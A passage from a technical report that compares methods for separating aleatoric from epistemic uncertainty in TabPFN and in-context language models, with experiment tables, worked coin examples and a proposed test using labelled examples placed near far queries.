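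For small variances, the epistemic part is close to s²/(2g(1 − g)), which also gives 0.020 here. Fortini and colleagues avoid this approximation because it becomes unstable when g is near 0 or 1 and can make the aleatoric term negative. Using a Beta distribution is an assumption, and other distributions with the same mean and variance have slightly different average entropies. With more than two classes, a Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the Beta, replaces it. Its parameters are chosen to match the predicted probabilities and the sum of the variances across classes.

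### Coverage inside the range of the data

Fortini and colleagues tested whether the bands have about the right width by generating data from five known processes with ten features each. They drew 50 datasets per process and used TabPFN 2.5 to compute bands at 100 queries. The table gives the share of 95% bands that contained the true probability, with the average width in brackets.

| Process | Updates, 200 rows | Updates, 1,000 rows | Bootstrap, 1,000 rows | Martingale posterior, 1,000 rows |
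|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, even noise | 0.97 (0.39) | 1.00 (0.25) | 0.91 (0.30) | 1.00 (0.55) |
| Linear, uneven noise | 0.90 (0.38) | 0.99 (0.29) | 0.92 (0.35) | 1.00 (0.50) |
| Poisson counts | 0.87 (0.07) | 0.98 (0.10) | 0.85 (0.10) | 0.07 (0.00) |
| Two classes | 0.95 (0.30) | 0.98 (0.22) | 0.92 (0.44) | – |
| Four classes | 0.87 (0.30) | 0.99 (0.25) | 0.90 (0.28) | – |

With 1,000 rows, the update method's bands met their target of covering 80 per cent of true values on every process. They were narrower than the bootstrap's on all but the Poisson counts, where the two tied. They were still somewhat wider than necessary, covering between 84 and 96 per cent of true values, so the method tended to overstate the epistemic variance at these queries.

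Fortini and colleagues also computed wider bands meant to contain the truth at all 100 queries at once. With 200 rows, the bands did so in 48 to 90 per cent of the datasets, depending on the process. With 1,000 rows, they did so in at least 96 per cent.

All these queries came from the same ten-dimensional box as the context rows, so the results support the method within that box but provide no evidence about queries far from it.

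### The bootstrap and the martingale posterior

The bootstrap treats the context as if it were the population. It draws n rows from the context with replacement, so some may repeat and others may be left out, and reruns TabPFN on them. This experiment repeats the process 200 times and uses the spread of the predictions as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Repeated rows are a weak point of the bootstrap, since TabPFN may not treat a copy like a new observation. To measure the effect, *TabCUQ* compared bootstrap variances with the actual variance of TabPFN 2.6's predictions across 100 fresh contexts, each with 300 rows from a noisy sine curve. On average, the bootstrap variance was 1.64 times the actual variance. Drawing smaller samples without replacement and rescaling underestimated the variance, giving 0.45 times the actual value.

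A spread that is too large should make intervals cover the true value too often, but the bootstrap intervals in the table above covered it too rarely. Bias can explain the difference. At one query in the sine experiment, about 1.7 standard deviations from the mean input, TabPFN's predictions averaged 0.566 across the contexts while the true value was 0.736, so an interval built only from spread is centred on the wrong value. *TabCUQ* widens its intervals to allow for bias, which raised average coverage on seven real tasks from 0.61–0.84 to 0.97–1.00. The update method has no such allowance. If TabPFN's predictions settle early on a wrong value, the later updates are small and the band is narrow.

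*Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) introduced the martingale posterior. The method draws a label from the model's prediction, adds it to the data, predicts again, and repeats this for many steps. Each run ends with a different imagined dataset, and the spread of the final answers across runs is the epistemic uncertainty. Ng and colleagues apply this directly to TabPFN, copying the input of each new row from an earlier row. They estimate uncertainty about summaries of a whole population, such as regression coefficients, rather than about the prediction for one query.

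Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, avoid the repeated runs by calling TabPFN only once for the query. They then update its prediction with a fixed formula, a Gaussian copula update, which has the martingale property by construction. The update treats each simulated label as an observation at the query itself, and shifts the predicted distribution less as labels accumulate.

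They tested their method on eight real datasets, using 90% intervals for the 90th percentile of the label. The true percentile is unknown for real data, so they compared the intervals with predictions from a separate model that had about four times as much data. Their method with TabPFN had coverage between 0.79 and 0.99, compared with 0.57 to 0.90 for the bootstrap, and was faster on every dataset. They describe the method of Fortini and colleagues as orders of magnitude slower than theirs.

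Fortini and colleagues found the copula method less reliable. Its bands were roughly twice as wide as those from their own method on the two linear processes, and had almost zero width on the Poisson counts. The copula method also doesn't apply directly to class labels. Part of the difference may be because Fortini and colleagues tuned a smoothing parameter that Nagler and Rügamer keep at 0.99.

The copula method has a more basic limitation for queries far from the data. Nagler and Rügamer's version starts from the predicted distribution and sets its step sizes from the numbers of rows and features. Two queries with the same predicted distribution and the same context therefore get the same epistemic uncertainty, whether the spread reflects noise or ignorance, as with the three coins. The update method at least uses the earlier predictions as well as the final one.

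### Gaps in the data

A gap in the middle of the data tests whether a method detects where data is missing. Fortini and colleagues used seven one-feature processes, with half the inputs between −8 and −2 and the other half between 2 and 8. The bands widened visibly inside the gap for six of the processes, but only slightly for the seventh, which had two classes.

In that process, the probability of class 1 changes only from about 0.38 at one edge of the gap to 0.44 at the other. The rows on both sides therefore support similar predictions, which may be why new rows moved the prediction in the middle so little. Fortini and colleagues don't explain this result, but if this explanation is right, the method is more sensitive to conflicting evidence from the rows around a gap than to the absence of rows inside it.

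Bands also widened on real data from 753 married women, where the task was to predict whether each woman was in the labour force from family income alone, excluding her own earnings. The bands were narrowest at middle incomes and widened at high incomes, where the dataset has few women.

### Far queries on a line and in the plane

Fortini and colleagues say that in a good split, epistemic uncertainty should fall as the context grows and be largest far from the observed inputs, while aleatoric uncertainty should dominate where classes overlap or labels are noisy.

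The one-feature logistic test satisfied all three properties, though Fortini and colleagues claim the first only for test inputs within the range of the data. They used seven test inputs between −15 and 15 and averaged the split over 50 datasets for each context size from 75 to 200 rows. Epistemic uncertainty was highest at the inputs outside the range of the data, and it shrank with more rows at the inputs within that range. Aleatoric uncertainty peaked at the test input nearest the decision boundary.

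The second property failed on the two moons and three spirals datasets. Far from the data, TabPFN's total entropy was high but the epistemic part was low, so the method assigned almost all the uncertainty to noise. Aleatoric uncertainty was high where the classes overlap, as it should be.

Fortini and colleagues report the low epistemic values and suggest that they could help keep Bayesian optimisation close to known data. They also say that the split "largely matches" the desired properties. Their abstract limits the claim about sparse regions to those within the span of the context data, which fits the gap experiments. But the split clearly fails their own second property on the moons and spirals. The logistic result doesn't make up for this failure, because it comes from a single process with one feature.

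They do not explain why the logistic test came out differently. Perhaps the labels on a line follow a trend, and each new row changes how TabPFN extends it, so the far predictions keep moving. Around the moons and spirals, the far predictions may have reached equal probabilities early and stayed there. Plotting gₖ against k for a few far queries in each test would show whether this happened.

### How a steady prediction becomes noise

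If the prediction for a far query is 0.5 after every row, every Dₖ is 0, so the epistemic variance is 0 and the full 0.693 nats count as aleatoric. The rule for single-class prefixes adds a little epistemic variance. In a 30-row context whose first two rows differ in class, the rule sets g₁ to 0 or 1, so the prediction moves by 0.5 at the second row. This adds 4 × 0.25 / 30² = 0.0011 to the variance, or about 0.002 nats.

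The reading is low even for some predictions that change as examples are added. The table assumes a balanced context of 100 rows and a final prediction of 0.5, and ignores prefixes that contain only one class.

| Far prediction as rows are added | Average k²Dₖ² | Epistemic variance | Epistemic (nats) | Aleatoric (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Follows the context frequencies | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.688 |
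| Moves by 1/k at row k | 1 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.673 |

A model that falls back to the context frequencies changes its prediction by about 0.5/k when row k is added, because one more label shifts the shares by that much. Its epistemic uncertainty is less than 1 per cent of the total. Low epistemic uncertainty far from the moons and spirals therefore can't show whether a model falls back to the context frequencies or to maximum entropy.

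The theorem behind the method doesn't cover the first row of the table, because it requires V to be positive and V is 0 when the prediction never moves. The calculation still returns a number, which a user could easily mistake for a finding that the labels in that region are noisy. The number reflects the fact that none of the context rows changed the prediction, which is what happens if the context carries no information about the query. Whether a low reading is then an error depends on what the user wants it to measure.

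Fortini and colleagues' second estimator uses simulated updates instead of past ones. It draws 1,000 possible next rows, with inputs copied from the context and labels drawn from TabPFN's predictions, and averages the squared change each would make to the prediction for the query. With 1,000 context rows, its bands were 1.5 to 2.5 times as wide as those from past updates. However, it wouldn't help with a prediction far from the data that stays at 0.5, because the simulated rows reuse existing inputs and so none of them lands near the query.

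## Splitting uncertainty by adding hypothetical examples

Variational uncertainty decomposition, which Jayasekera and colleagues designed for language models, adds a made-up example to the context and measures how much more certain the prediction for the query becomes. If it becomes much more certain whichever label the made-up example carries, most of the original uncertainty came from a lack of data. The made-up example can sit right beside a far query, whereas the predictive-update method uses only rows already in the context, none of which is nearby. Variational uncertainty decomposition needs only output probabilities, so it could also run on TabPFN.

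### One made-up example at a time

For a query x and a context D in a classification task, the procedure is:

1. Record the model's class probabilities for x and their entropy.
2. Choose an auxiliary input z, and record the probability that the model gives to each possible label there.
3. Add z to the context with one of these labels, predict x again, and record the new entropy. Do this for every label in turn.
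4. Average the new entropies, weighting each by the label's probability from step 2.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other auxiliary inputs, discard those that fail a consistency check, and keep the lowest average.

Step 4 computes

V(z) = Σₖ p(u = k | z, D) H[p(y | x, D, (z, k))]

where u is the hypothetical label. The lowest V(z) is the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, unless the original entropy is lower still, in which case that replaces it. The rest of the original entropy is the epistemic estimate. Numerical labels have too many possible values to try them all, so Jayasekera and colleagues sample some from the model's own predictions.

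The three coins have no inputs, so for them a made-up example is just another flip.

| Coin | Hypothetical flips | Average new entropy (nats) | Epistemic estimate | Exact epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias from Beta(1,1) | 1 | 0.637 | 0.057 | 0.193 |
| Bias from Beta(1,1) | 10 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

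The estimate is exact for the fair coin and for the coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed. For the coin of unknown bias, one flip moves the prediction only to 2/3 or 1/3, so the estimate is less than a third of the true value.

### Why the average is an upper bound

The proof applies the standard split to each enlarged context. The entropy of each new prediction equals the average entropy under the rules that remain plausible, plus the epistemic uncertainty that remains. Now average over the hypothetical labels. For a Bayesian predictor, the updated beliefs about the rule average back to the original beliefs, because imagined data contain no new information. The first part therefore becomes the original aleatoric uncertainty, and

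V(z) = aleatoric uncertainty + average remaining epistemic uncertainty

The last term can't be negative, so V(z) is never below the aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting V(z) from the total then gives a lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty. The bound holds for every z, so the method can search for the lowest V(z).

The epistemic estimate also equals the mutual information between the auxiliary input's hypothetical label and the query's label. It is therefore zero when the hypothetical label carries no information about the query's label, however uncertain the model is about the rule.

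Jayasekera and colleagues calculate the gap between the bound and the exact value for models with known formulas. For a Gaussian process with one auxiliary input placed exactly at the query, the gap is

½ ln(1 + s²/(s² + σ²))

where s² is the variance of the function at the query and σ² is the noise variance. This is always below ½ ln 2, or 0.347 nats, even for a far query. Suppose s² = 1 far from the data. With σ² = 0.01, the estimate is 1.96 nats and the exact value 2.31. With σ² = 1, the estimate is only 0.144 against an exact 0.347, because one noisy label reveals less about the function.

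The bound also loosens as data accumulate. If a quantity has prior variance 1 and is observed k times with noise variance 1, its exact epistemic variance is 1/(k + 1), but one hypothetical observation recovers only 1/(k + 2) of that variance. That fraction is half with no data and an eleventh after nine observations. So when the epistemic estimate falls as the context grows, some of the fall may come from the estimator.

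### Where to put the auxiliary input

Jayasekera and colleagues use one auxiliary input at a time and compare four ways of choosing it. The table gives average ranks for the language model Qwen2.5-7B on a logistic regression task, where 1 is the lowest value. The last column ranks how much adding the example shifts the average prediction, which ideally stays the same.

| Auxiliary input | Rank of aleatoric estimate | Rank of shift |
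|---|---|---|
| Random, from a normal distribution fitted to the context | 3.77 | 1.99 |
| Bayesian optimisation, which searches for a low V(z) | 2.93 | 2.27 |
| Small random change to the query | 2.01 | 2.31 |
| The query itself | 1.29 | 3.43 |

Random inputs gave the loosest bounds. Their aleatoric estimates rose in regions with few examples, probably because a label near the middle of the context gives little information about a distant query. Repeating the query gave the lowest estimates but also the largest shifts.

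As a compromise, the method creates auxiliary inputs by making small changes to the query. It shifts each feature by a random amount with a standard deviation one-tenth of that feature's spread in the context, so the auxiliary inputs stay close to the query even when the query is far from the context examples. With 15 auxiliary inputs and two classes, the method needs 46 predictions per query, each averaged over several orderings of the examples.

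### Order dependence and the consistency check

The proof assumes a Bayesian predictor that ignores the order of the examples, so Jayasekera and colleagues average a language model's predictions over several shuffles. In their logistic regression test, shuffling also reduced how much a made-up example shifted the average prediction.

Averaging removes much of the order dependence from the output, but disagreement between orderings can still affect the split. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 for half the orderings and 0.1 for the other half, whatever label the made-up example carries. The average is 0.5 before and after the addition, so the method counts all 0.693 nats as noise, even though the uncertainty comes from the model's sensitivity to order.

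The consistency check addresses another violation. It tests the martingale property for a single added example, which requires the average of the new predictions, weighted by the probabilities of the hypothetical labels, to equal the original prediction. Jayasekera and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and reject the auxiliary inputs with the largest values.

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to "yes" for a query, and considers both labels equally likely at z. Adding z raises the query prediction to 0.95 if z is labeled "yes" and to 0.75 if it is labeled "no". The average entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.380 nats, so without the check the method would report 0.313 nats of epistemic uncertainty. But 0.270 nats of that come from the average prediction moving from 0.5 to 0.85, when in a Bayesian model it would stay at 0.5. Only the remaining 0.042 nats come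 from the choice of label.

However, the check is relative because it sets the threshold at a chosen rank among the candidates' divergences, so enough candidates always pass. Even if every candidate shifts the average badly, the method still uses the ones that shift it least. When the auxiliary input is the query itself, there is only one candidate and Jayasekera and colleagues skip the check.

The method's main weakness is that a language model can pass both tests without matching any Bayesian model. The drift that Falck and colleagues found over long runs of generated data is one sign of this. In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, Liu and colleagues found that trained transformers matched the Bayes-optimal answer on familiar tasks but did not necessarily perform Bayesian inference when the tasks changed. Without an underlying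 Bayesian model, there is no posterior over rules and no exact aleatoric value for V(z) to bound. Jayasekera and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and call the method approximately Bayesian.

They also tried the martingale posterior, which fits a simple model to each run of generated data. The results depended heavily on the choice of simple model, a choice their own method does not require. For Qwen2.5-14B on logistic regression, the distance between the resulting total uncertainty and the language model's own ranged from 1.0 with cubic features to 7.8 with a kernel model.

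### Logistic regression, moons and spirals

The main toy experiments used Qwen2.5-14B, with the numbers written into the prompt as text.

| Test | Examples in the prompt | Auxiliary inputs per query |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one feature | 15 | 15 small changes |
| Linear regression, one feature | 15 | 5 small changes |
| Regression with gaps, one feature | 30 | 5 small changes |
| Two moons | 30 | 15 small changes |
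| Three spirals | 200 | the query itself |

Across these tests, Jayasekera and colleagues report that epistemic uncertainty increased with distance from the examples. In the classification tests, aleatoric uncertainty was concentrated near the boundary between classes. In the regression test with gaps, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in two clusters and 2 in the third, and the aleatoric estimate distinguished the low-noise clusters from the noisy one.

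In the logistic task, epistemic uncertainty fell at all seven test inputs as the number of examples in the context grew, and was highest at the five inputs outside the usual range. Aleatoric uncertainty stayed fairly stable and was highest at x = 0, the test input nearest the true boundary at x = 2.

These results don't establish that the language model falls back to equal probabilities. Jayasekera and colleagues describe the far regions in terms of epistemic uncertainty, but they don't report total entropy there or compare it with its maximum. A model can have high epistemic uncertainty and still make a fairly confident prediction. For example, if it gives one of two classes a probability of 0.9, the total entropy is 0.325 nats, less than half the two-class maximum. If the aleatoric estimate is 0.1 nats, the other 0.225 nats are epistemic. The moons grid also ends close to the data, as in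 the TabPFN tests.

The epistemic values may also be high because a language model copies the label of an example that looks almost identical to the query. Far from the context, adding a made-up neighbour labelled "yes" would then push the predicted probability of "yes" close to 1, and adding one labelled "no" would push it close to 0. The method would classify nearly all the uncertainty as epistemic, and the consistency check would still pass, because the new predictions would average to about the original one. But copying can't explain everything, since in the logistic test the aleatoric estimate stayed close to the total near the boundary, where complete copying would have reduced it to zero.

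On the moons and spirals, these results are the opposite of those of Fortini and colleagues, who found that TabPFN had low epistemic uncertainty far from the data. On the logistic task, both groups found that epistemic uncertainty was highest outside the range of the context. The conflict on the moons and spirals could come from the models, since Qwen2.5 and TabPFN learned from very different data. It could equally come from the estimators, since one adds a label beside the query and the other tracks the effect of rows already in the context. The spirals also differed in noise.

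Running both estimators on both models would separate these explanations. Fortini and colleagues describe the variational method as using internal probes for language models, but its probes are ordinary examples in the prompt, so it could also run on TabPFN. It would be simpler there because no shuffling is necessary.

### Choosing between five buttons

A bandit task offers a more practical test, because an agent must decide which options are worth trying again. Jayasekera and colleagues used five buttons, each of which pays 1 or 0 with a fixed probability. The best button's probability was 0.2 higher than that of the other four. On each of 200 turns, the agent pressed the button with the highest value of

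expected reward + α × uncertainty

where uncertainty was either the total variance or the epistemic variance, and α was 2 or 5.

Adding α times the total variance to each button's expected reward can give a worse button the highest score. If the best button pays with probability 0.8 and the others with 0.6, the variances of their outcomes are 0.16 and 0.24. At α = 5, the variance term adds 0.4 more to a worse button's score than to the best button's, which is twice the best button's 0.2 advantage in expected reward. At α = 2, it adds 0.16 more, which cancels most of that advantage.

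The table gives the average reward lost per turn with these probabilities, for Qwen2.5-14B over ten runs. The largest possible loss is 0.2.

| Uncertainty | α | Average loss | Average loss in the worst three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 2 | 0.076 | 0.199 |
| Epistemic variance | 2 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| Total variance | 5 | 0.151 | 0.195 |
| Epistemic variance | 5 | 0.092 | 0.135 |

In 30 per cent of runs at α = 2 and 70 per cent at α = 5, the agent using total variance never pressed the best button during the second half of the run. This never happened with epistemic variance. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that uses no language model, lost 0.094 on average.

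The advantage didn't hold in every setting. With Llama-3.1-8B, total variance did better in two of the six settings, both on average and in the worst runs. It also had the lower average loss in two Qwen2.5-14B settings (0.100 against 0.124, and 0.035 against 0.068). The 0.035 is suspect because the worst three of those ten runs reportedly averaged 0.198, which alone would bring the overall average to at least 0.059.

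### Unfamiliar questions

Jayasekera and colleagues also tested whether epistemic uncertainty helps detect questions unlike those in the prompt. They prompted Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 15 yes/no questions from one dataset, then tested it on 120 questions, half from the same dataset and half from another. The datasets were BoolQA (reading comprehension), HotpotQA (questions based on Wikipedia) and PubMedQA (questions from biomedical abstracts). The auxiliary inputs were 20 rephrasings of each test question.

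The score is the AUC, the probability that a random unfamiliar question gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset in the prompt | Unfamiliar dataset | AUC, total uncertainty | AUC, epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQA | HotpotQA | 0.355 | 0.600 |
| BoolQA | PubMedQA | 0.570 | 0.395 |
| HotpotQA | BoolQA | 0.712 | 0.780 |
| HotpotQA | PubMedQA | 0.754 | 0.775 |
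| PubMedQA | BoolQA | 0.679 | 0.471 |
| PubMedQA | HotpotQA | 0.382 | 0.483 |

Jayasekera and colleagues emphasise that epistemic uncertainty did better than total uncertainty in most pairs (four out of six). But it did worse than guessing in three of the six, and the averages are almost the same, at 0.584 for epistemic and 0.575 for total uncertainty.

Total uncertainty seems to depend more on which dataset a question comes from than on whether that dataset is familiar. HotpotQA questions tended to receive lower uncertainty than the others whether or not the prompt contained HotpotQA examples. Total uncertainty was therefore good at detecting questions from the other datasets when HotpotQA was familiar, but did worse than chance when HotpotQA was unfamiliar.

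A smaller experiment used the aleatoric estimate to decide which questions to refuse. On 60 computer science questions, refusing the most uncertain tenth raised accuracy from 76.7 to 85.2 per cent, compared with 83.3 per cent when questions were refused by total uncertainty. On 60 moral questions, accuracy rose from 68.3 to 72.2 per cent with the aleatoric estimate and to 70.4 per cent with total uncertainty. Each set had 54 questions left after the refusals, so the two methods differed by only one correct answer per set.

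### Reading the task from attention heads

*Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (Chung, Song and colleagues, ACL 2026) splits the uncertainty without adding examples. It builds on earlier evidence that certain attention heads, the separate attention computations within each layer of a transformer, carry a compact representation of the task in the prompt.

To find these heads, they shuffle the labels in the prompt, which usually makes the model's answers worse. They then replace one head's output at a time with its average output on correctly labelled prompts, and measure how the probability of the right answer changes. They keep the 20 heads with the largest effects. For a new prompt, they sum these heads' outputs to form a "self-function vector" and add it to the model's internal state about a third of the way through the network. They use the entropy of the resulting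 prediction as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and count the rest of the total uncertainty as epistemic.

The method uses a single vector in place of a rule drawn from the posterior, although aleatoric uncertainty is an average over many such rules. Chung and colleagues justify this by showing that averaging over 50 random combinations of heads changed the estimate by only about 2 per cent. This tests how sensitive the estimate is to the choice of heads, but not whether the combinations represent different plausible rules. The estimate also has no guarantee like the variational bound, and its epistemic part becomes negative if adding the vector raises the entropy.

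To evaluate the method, they gave a growing share of the examples wrong labels, which should raise the aleatoric estimate. Separately, they reworded the query and inserted stray characters (turning "debris" into "de!br$is", for example), which should leave the aleatoric estimate unchanged. The table gives rank correlations between the estimates and the amount of change for Llama 2 70B.

| Change | Task | Total entropy | Aleatoric estimate |
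|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | WordNet vocabulary questions | 0.734 | 0.798 |
| Wrong labels | HellaSwag, sentence completion | 0.491 | 0.566 |
| Wrong labels | GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.389 | 0.476 |
| Wrong labels | AG News, news topics | 0.767 | 0.731 |
| Wrong labels | Emotion, emotions in text | 0.387 | 0.416 |
| Strange queries | WordNet vocabulary questions | 0.081 | 0.026 |

The aleatoric estimate followed label noise slightly better than total entropy on four of the five tasks, but on only two with the smaller Llama 2 7B. The near-zero correlation for strange queries is what a good aleatoric estimate should give, but it is little evidence about the epistemic part, and total entropy barely responded either. The method also helped detect wrong answers. For Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, its AUC was 0.749, compared with 0.554 for total entropy, after a search over layers and numbers of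 heads.

A misspelled question means the same as the original, and the examples in the prompt still show how to answer it, so it isn't far from the context in the way that a query about a pump at 140 °C is. These tests therefore provide no evidence about how the attention-head method behaves far from the context.

Chung and colleagues tested far queries in a preliminary experiment, but with the variational method. They used 30 examples from the two moons and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The queries moved up from the top of the upper moon and down from the bottom of the lower one, in steps of 0.2 units to a distance of 2.2. The furthest queries were more than four standard deviations beyond the moons, further than the grids in the other moons tests. Each path also leads away from the boundary between the classes, so a rise in uncertainty would probably not be due to class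 overlap.

Their main text and appendix give conflicting accounts of the result. The main text says that in large models epistemic uncertainty increased with distance while aleatoric uncertainty stayed mostly fixed, which would agree with Jayasekera and colleagues' maps. The appendix describes stable epistemic uncertainty and increasing aleatoric uncertainty, which would be closer to the TabPFN results.

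## Checking whether low epistemic uncertainty means knowledge

Fortini et al. and Jayasekera et al. used different models and got opposite results far from the moons and spirals. But their estimators can also give conflicting results for a single model, even one that makes perfect Bayesian predictions, as a case small enough to solve by hand shows.

### One coin in each of two regions

This case is an original calculation for this report. Every input lies in region A or region B, and each region has its own coin that determines the labels. The coins' biases are drawn independently from Beta(1,1). The context rows all lie in A, and the query lies in B. In the pump example, A could be the normal temperatures in the log and B the temperatures around 140 °C, if knowing about failures in one region didn't help predict failures in the other.

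An exact Bayesian predictor gives the query a probability of 0.5 no matter how many rows the context has. The query is equivalent to the first flip of a new coin, so 0.5 nats of its entropy are aleatoric and 0.193 are epistemic.

Because the prediction never changes, the predictive-update method returns an epistemic uncertainty of 0, apart from a small contribution from the rule for single-class prefixes. The method's theorem excludes such cases.

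With hypothetical labels, the result depends on where they go. A label in A leaves the prediction in B at 0.5, so the epistemic estimate is again 0. One label in B leaves an average entropy of 0.637 nats, as for the single coin of unknown bias. Two labels in B can be both "yes", both "no" or one of each, and each of these outcomes has a probability of 1/3. The predictions are then 3/4, 1/4 and 1/2, with an average entropy of 0.606 nats. For m labels, every count h of "yes" from 0 to m is equally likely, so the average is

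(1/(m + 1)) Σ H((h + 1)/(m + 2))

where H(p) is the entropy of a two-class prediction p and the sum runs over h from 0 to m. As m grows, this average falls towards 0.5, the exact aleatoric value.

| Method | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Predictive updates from rows in A | 0.693 | 0 |
| Hypothetical labels in A | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 hypothetical label in B | 0.637 | 0.057 |
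| 2 hypothetical labels in B | 0.606 | 0.087 |
| 10 hypothetical labels in B | 0.539 | 0.155 |
| 100 hypothetical labels in B | 0.505 | 0.188 |

Suppose instead that the predictor knows B's coin to be fair. Every row of the table would then correctly show 0.693 and 0. The update method therefore returns the same numbers whether the predictor knows everything about B's coin or nothing about it.

B contains no data, so the exact split there comes entirely from the prior. For a coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed, all 0.693 nats would be epistemic. *Decoupled PFNs* (2026) makes the same point for numerical labels, where even in a simple Gaussian model a continuous range of splits between noise and uncertainty about the signal can give the same predictive distribution.

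### Two meanings of "reducible"

A common definition of epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that more data could reduce. "More data" may mean more rows from the same source as the context, or rows from anywhere, including right beside the query.

In the two-region case, the source produces only rows in A, and adding more of them never changes the prediction in B. The update method's reading of 0 is therefore correct if "reducible" means reducible by data from the same source. It is wrong if data from anywhere counts, because enough labels from B would reveal B's coin and reduce the uncertainty by 0.193 nats on average.

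Even under the first meaning, labels in B may not be random. B's coin could be two-headed, which would make every label there "yes". The 0.693 nats that the method classifies as aleatoric are only the part of the uncertainty that this source cannot reduce.

Fortini and colleagues use both meanings. Their theorem describes where the prediction would settle if rows kept arriving from the same source. But they also say that epistemic uncertainty should be largest far from the observed inputs, which makes sense only if new rows could come from anywhere. An estimator built on the first meaning can easily fail a requirement based on the second, and this may have happened on the moons and spirals datasets.

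Jayasekera and colleagues describe epistemic uncertainty as reducible by "new and meaningful data", and their method puts made-up examples next to the query, which fits the second meaning. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025), a paper on choosing which questions to ask, defines it as the uncertainty that would disappear after infinitely many answers from the same person or other source. That definition doesn't settle which meaning applies, because if every question to a student concerned algebra, infinitely many answers might still reveal little about the student's geometry.

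A low reading can also be wrong under both meanings. Suppose 1 per cent of the source's rows fall in B. A context of 100 rows has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them, and the update method would then return 0, even though more rows from the same source would eventually reveal B's coin. Under the first meaning, the reading of 0 is correct only if the source never produces rows near the query.

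Neither method accounts for the fact that better measurements can also reduce uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which people normally treat as random but could predict better than chance if they knew the coin's full physical state. The paper concludes that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is unambiguous only within a chosen model. Pump failures that look random given temperature and vibration might be predictable with a pressure sensor.

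### Adding labelled examples near the query

The two-region case suggests a direct test of whether a far prediction of 0.5 reflects missing data:

1. Record the prediction for the far query.
2. Add an example labelled "yes" close to the query, and predict again.
3. Add a second "yes" example nearby, and predict again.
4. Return to the original context and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the label "no".

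The labels can be invented because the test measures how the model responds to them. It uses the same kind of made-up example as the hypothetical-label method, but keeps the individual predictions instead of averaging their entropies.

The table shows what different predictors would do. The context has 15 rows of each class, and all the added labels are "yes".

| Predictor | Before | 1 added | 2 added | 10 added |
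|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes, unknown bias, Beta(1,1) | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Exact Bayes, bias probably near 0.5, Beta(50,50) | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Exact Bayes, coin known to be fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fixed default of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Context frequencies | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Copy of any label close to the query | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If adding one or two nearby labels moves the prediction substantially, the low epistemic reading was wrong under the definition that counts uncertainty reducible by data from anywhere. If the prediction doesn't move, the result is ambiguous. The model may be certain that labels in that region are fair coin flips, or it may have a fixed default that ignores nearby labels. Adding ten labels helps distinguish a strong but adjustable belief from a fixed default, but no number of labels can distinguish a fixed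 default from complete certainty that the labels are fair coin flips.

The theory behind the test concerns predictions for several labels at once. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) considers a network that gives two labels equal probability for an image. The paper uses the network's prediction for a second label of the same image, given the first, to find out whether the image is ambiguous or the network lacks data. In region B, an exact Bayesian gives two "yes" labels in a row a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, compared with 1/4 for two heads from a coin known to be fair. *From Predictions to Decisions* uses the same kind of difference to distinguish its two agents.

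Preprocessing complicates the test because a distant context row stretches the feature scale. If 30 context rows have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, adding a row at 64 leaves the query only about 5.5 standard deviations from the new mean. This rescaling alone could move the prediction. But the "yes" and "no" runs have identical inputs, so any difference between their predictions must come from the labels. For the coin of unknown bias, that difference is 0.33 after one label and 0.5 after two.

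A second control places the added example equally far away in the opposite direction. If the prediction for the query moves just as much, the model is probably responding to how many examples each class has, not where they are. Testing several small distances from the query also makes more sense than using exact copies, because repeated rows had odd effects in McCarter's experiments on the first version of TabPFN.

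Nobody can compute the exact Bayesian answer for TabPFN, so 0.67 should not be treated as its target. A prior that favours rules with little noise would justify moving the prediction close to 1 after a single label. But a model that copies nearby labels would change its prediction just as much, so a large change doesn't show that the model makes good inferences about the region. The test also doesn't show whether the original prediction was accurate.

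Nobody appears to have published this test for a tabular model and a query far from its data. The closest work is on language models. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) compares two unfinished sentences about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that is uncertain about it lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, so a model can be uncertain about it without lacking any knowledge.

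The test takes several likely next words from the model. For each one, it builds a prompt containing the original text, that word, and the original text again. A model that lacks the fact should tend to repeat the word it has just read, which lowers its entropy. When the original text has many natural continuations, the model should be less likely to repeat the word. The score is the lowest entropy over the candidate words.

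Ahdritz and colleagues applied this test to LLaMA 7B, using Wikipedia articles written after its training data ended. They counted the model's uncertainty as epistemic wherever the larger LLaMA 65B was nearly certain. They describe the test's accuracy as non-trivial. Simple classifiers trained on the 7B model's activations reached an AUC above 0.9 at predicting when the larger model would be confident.

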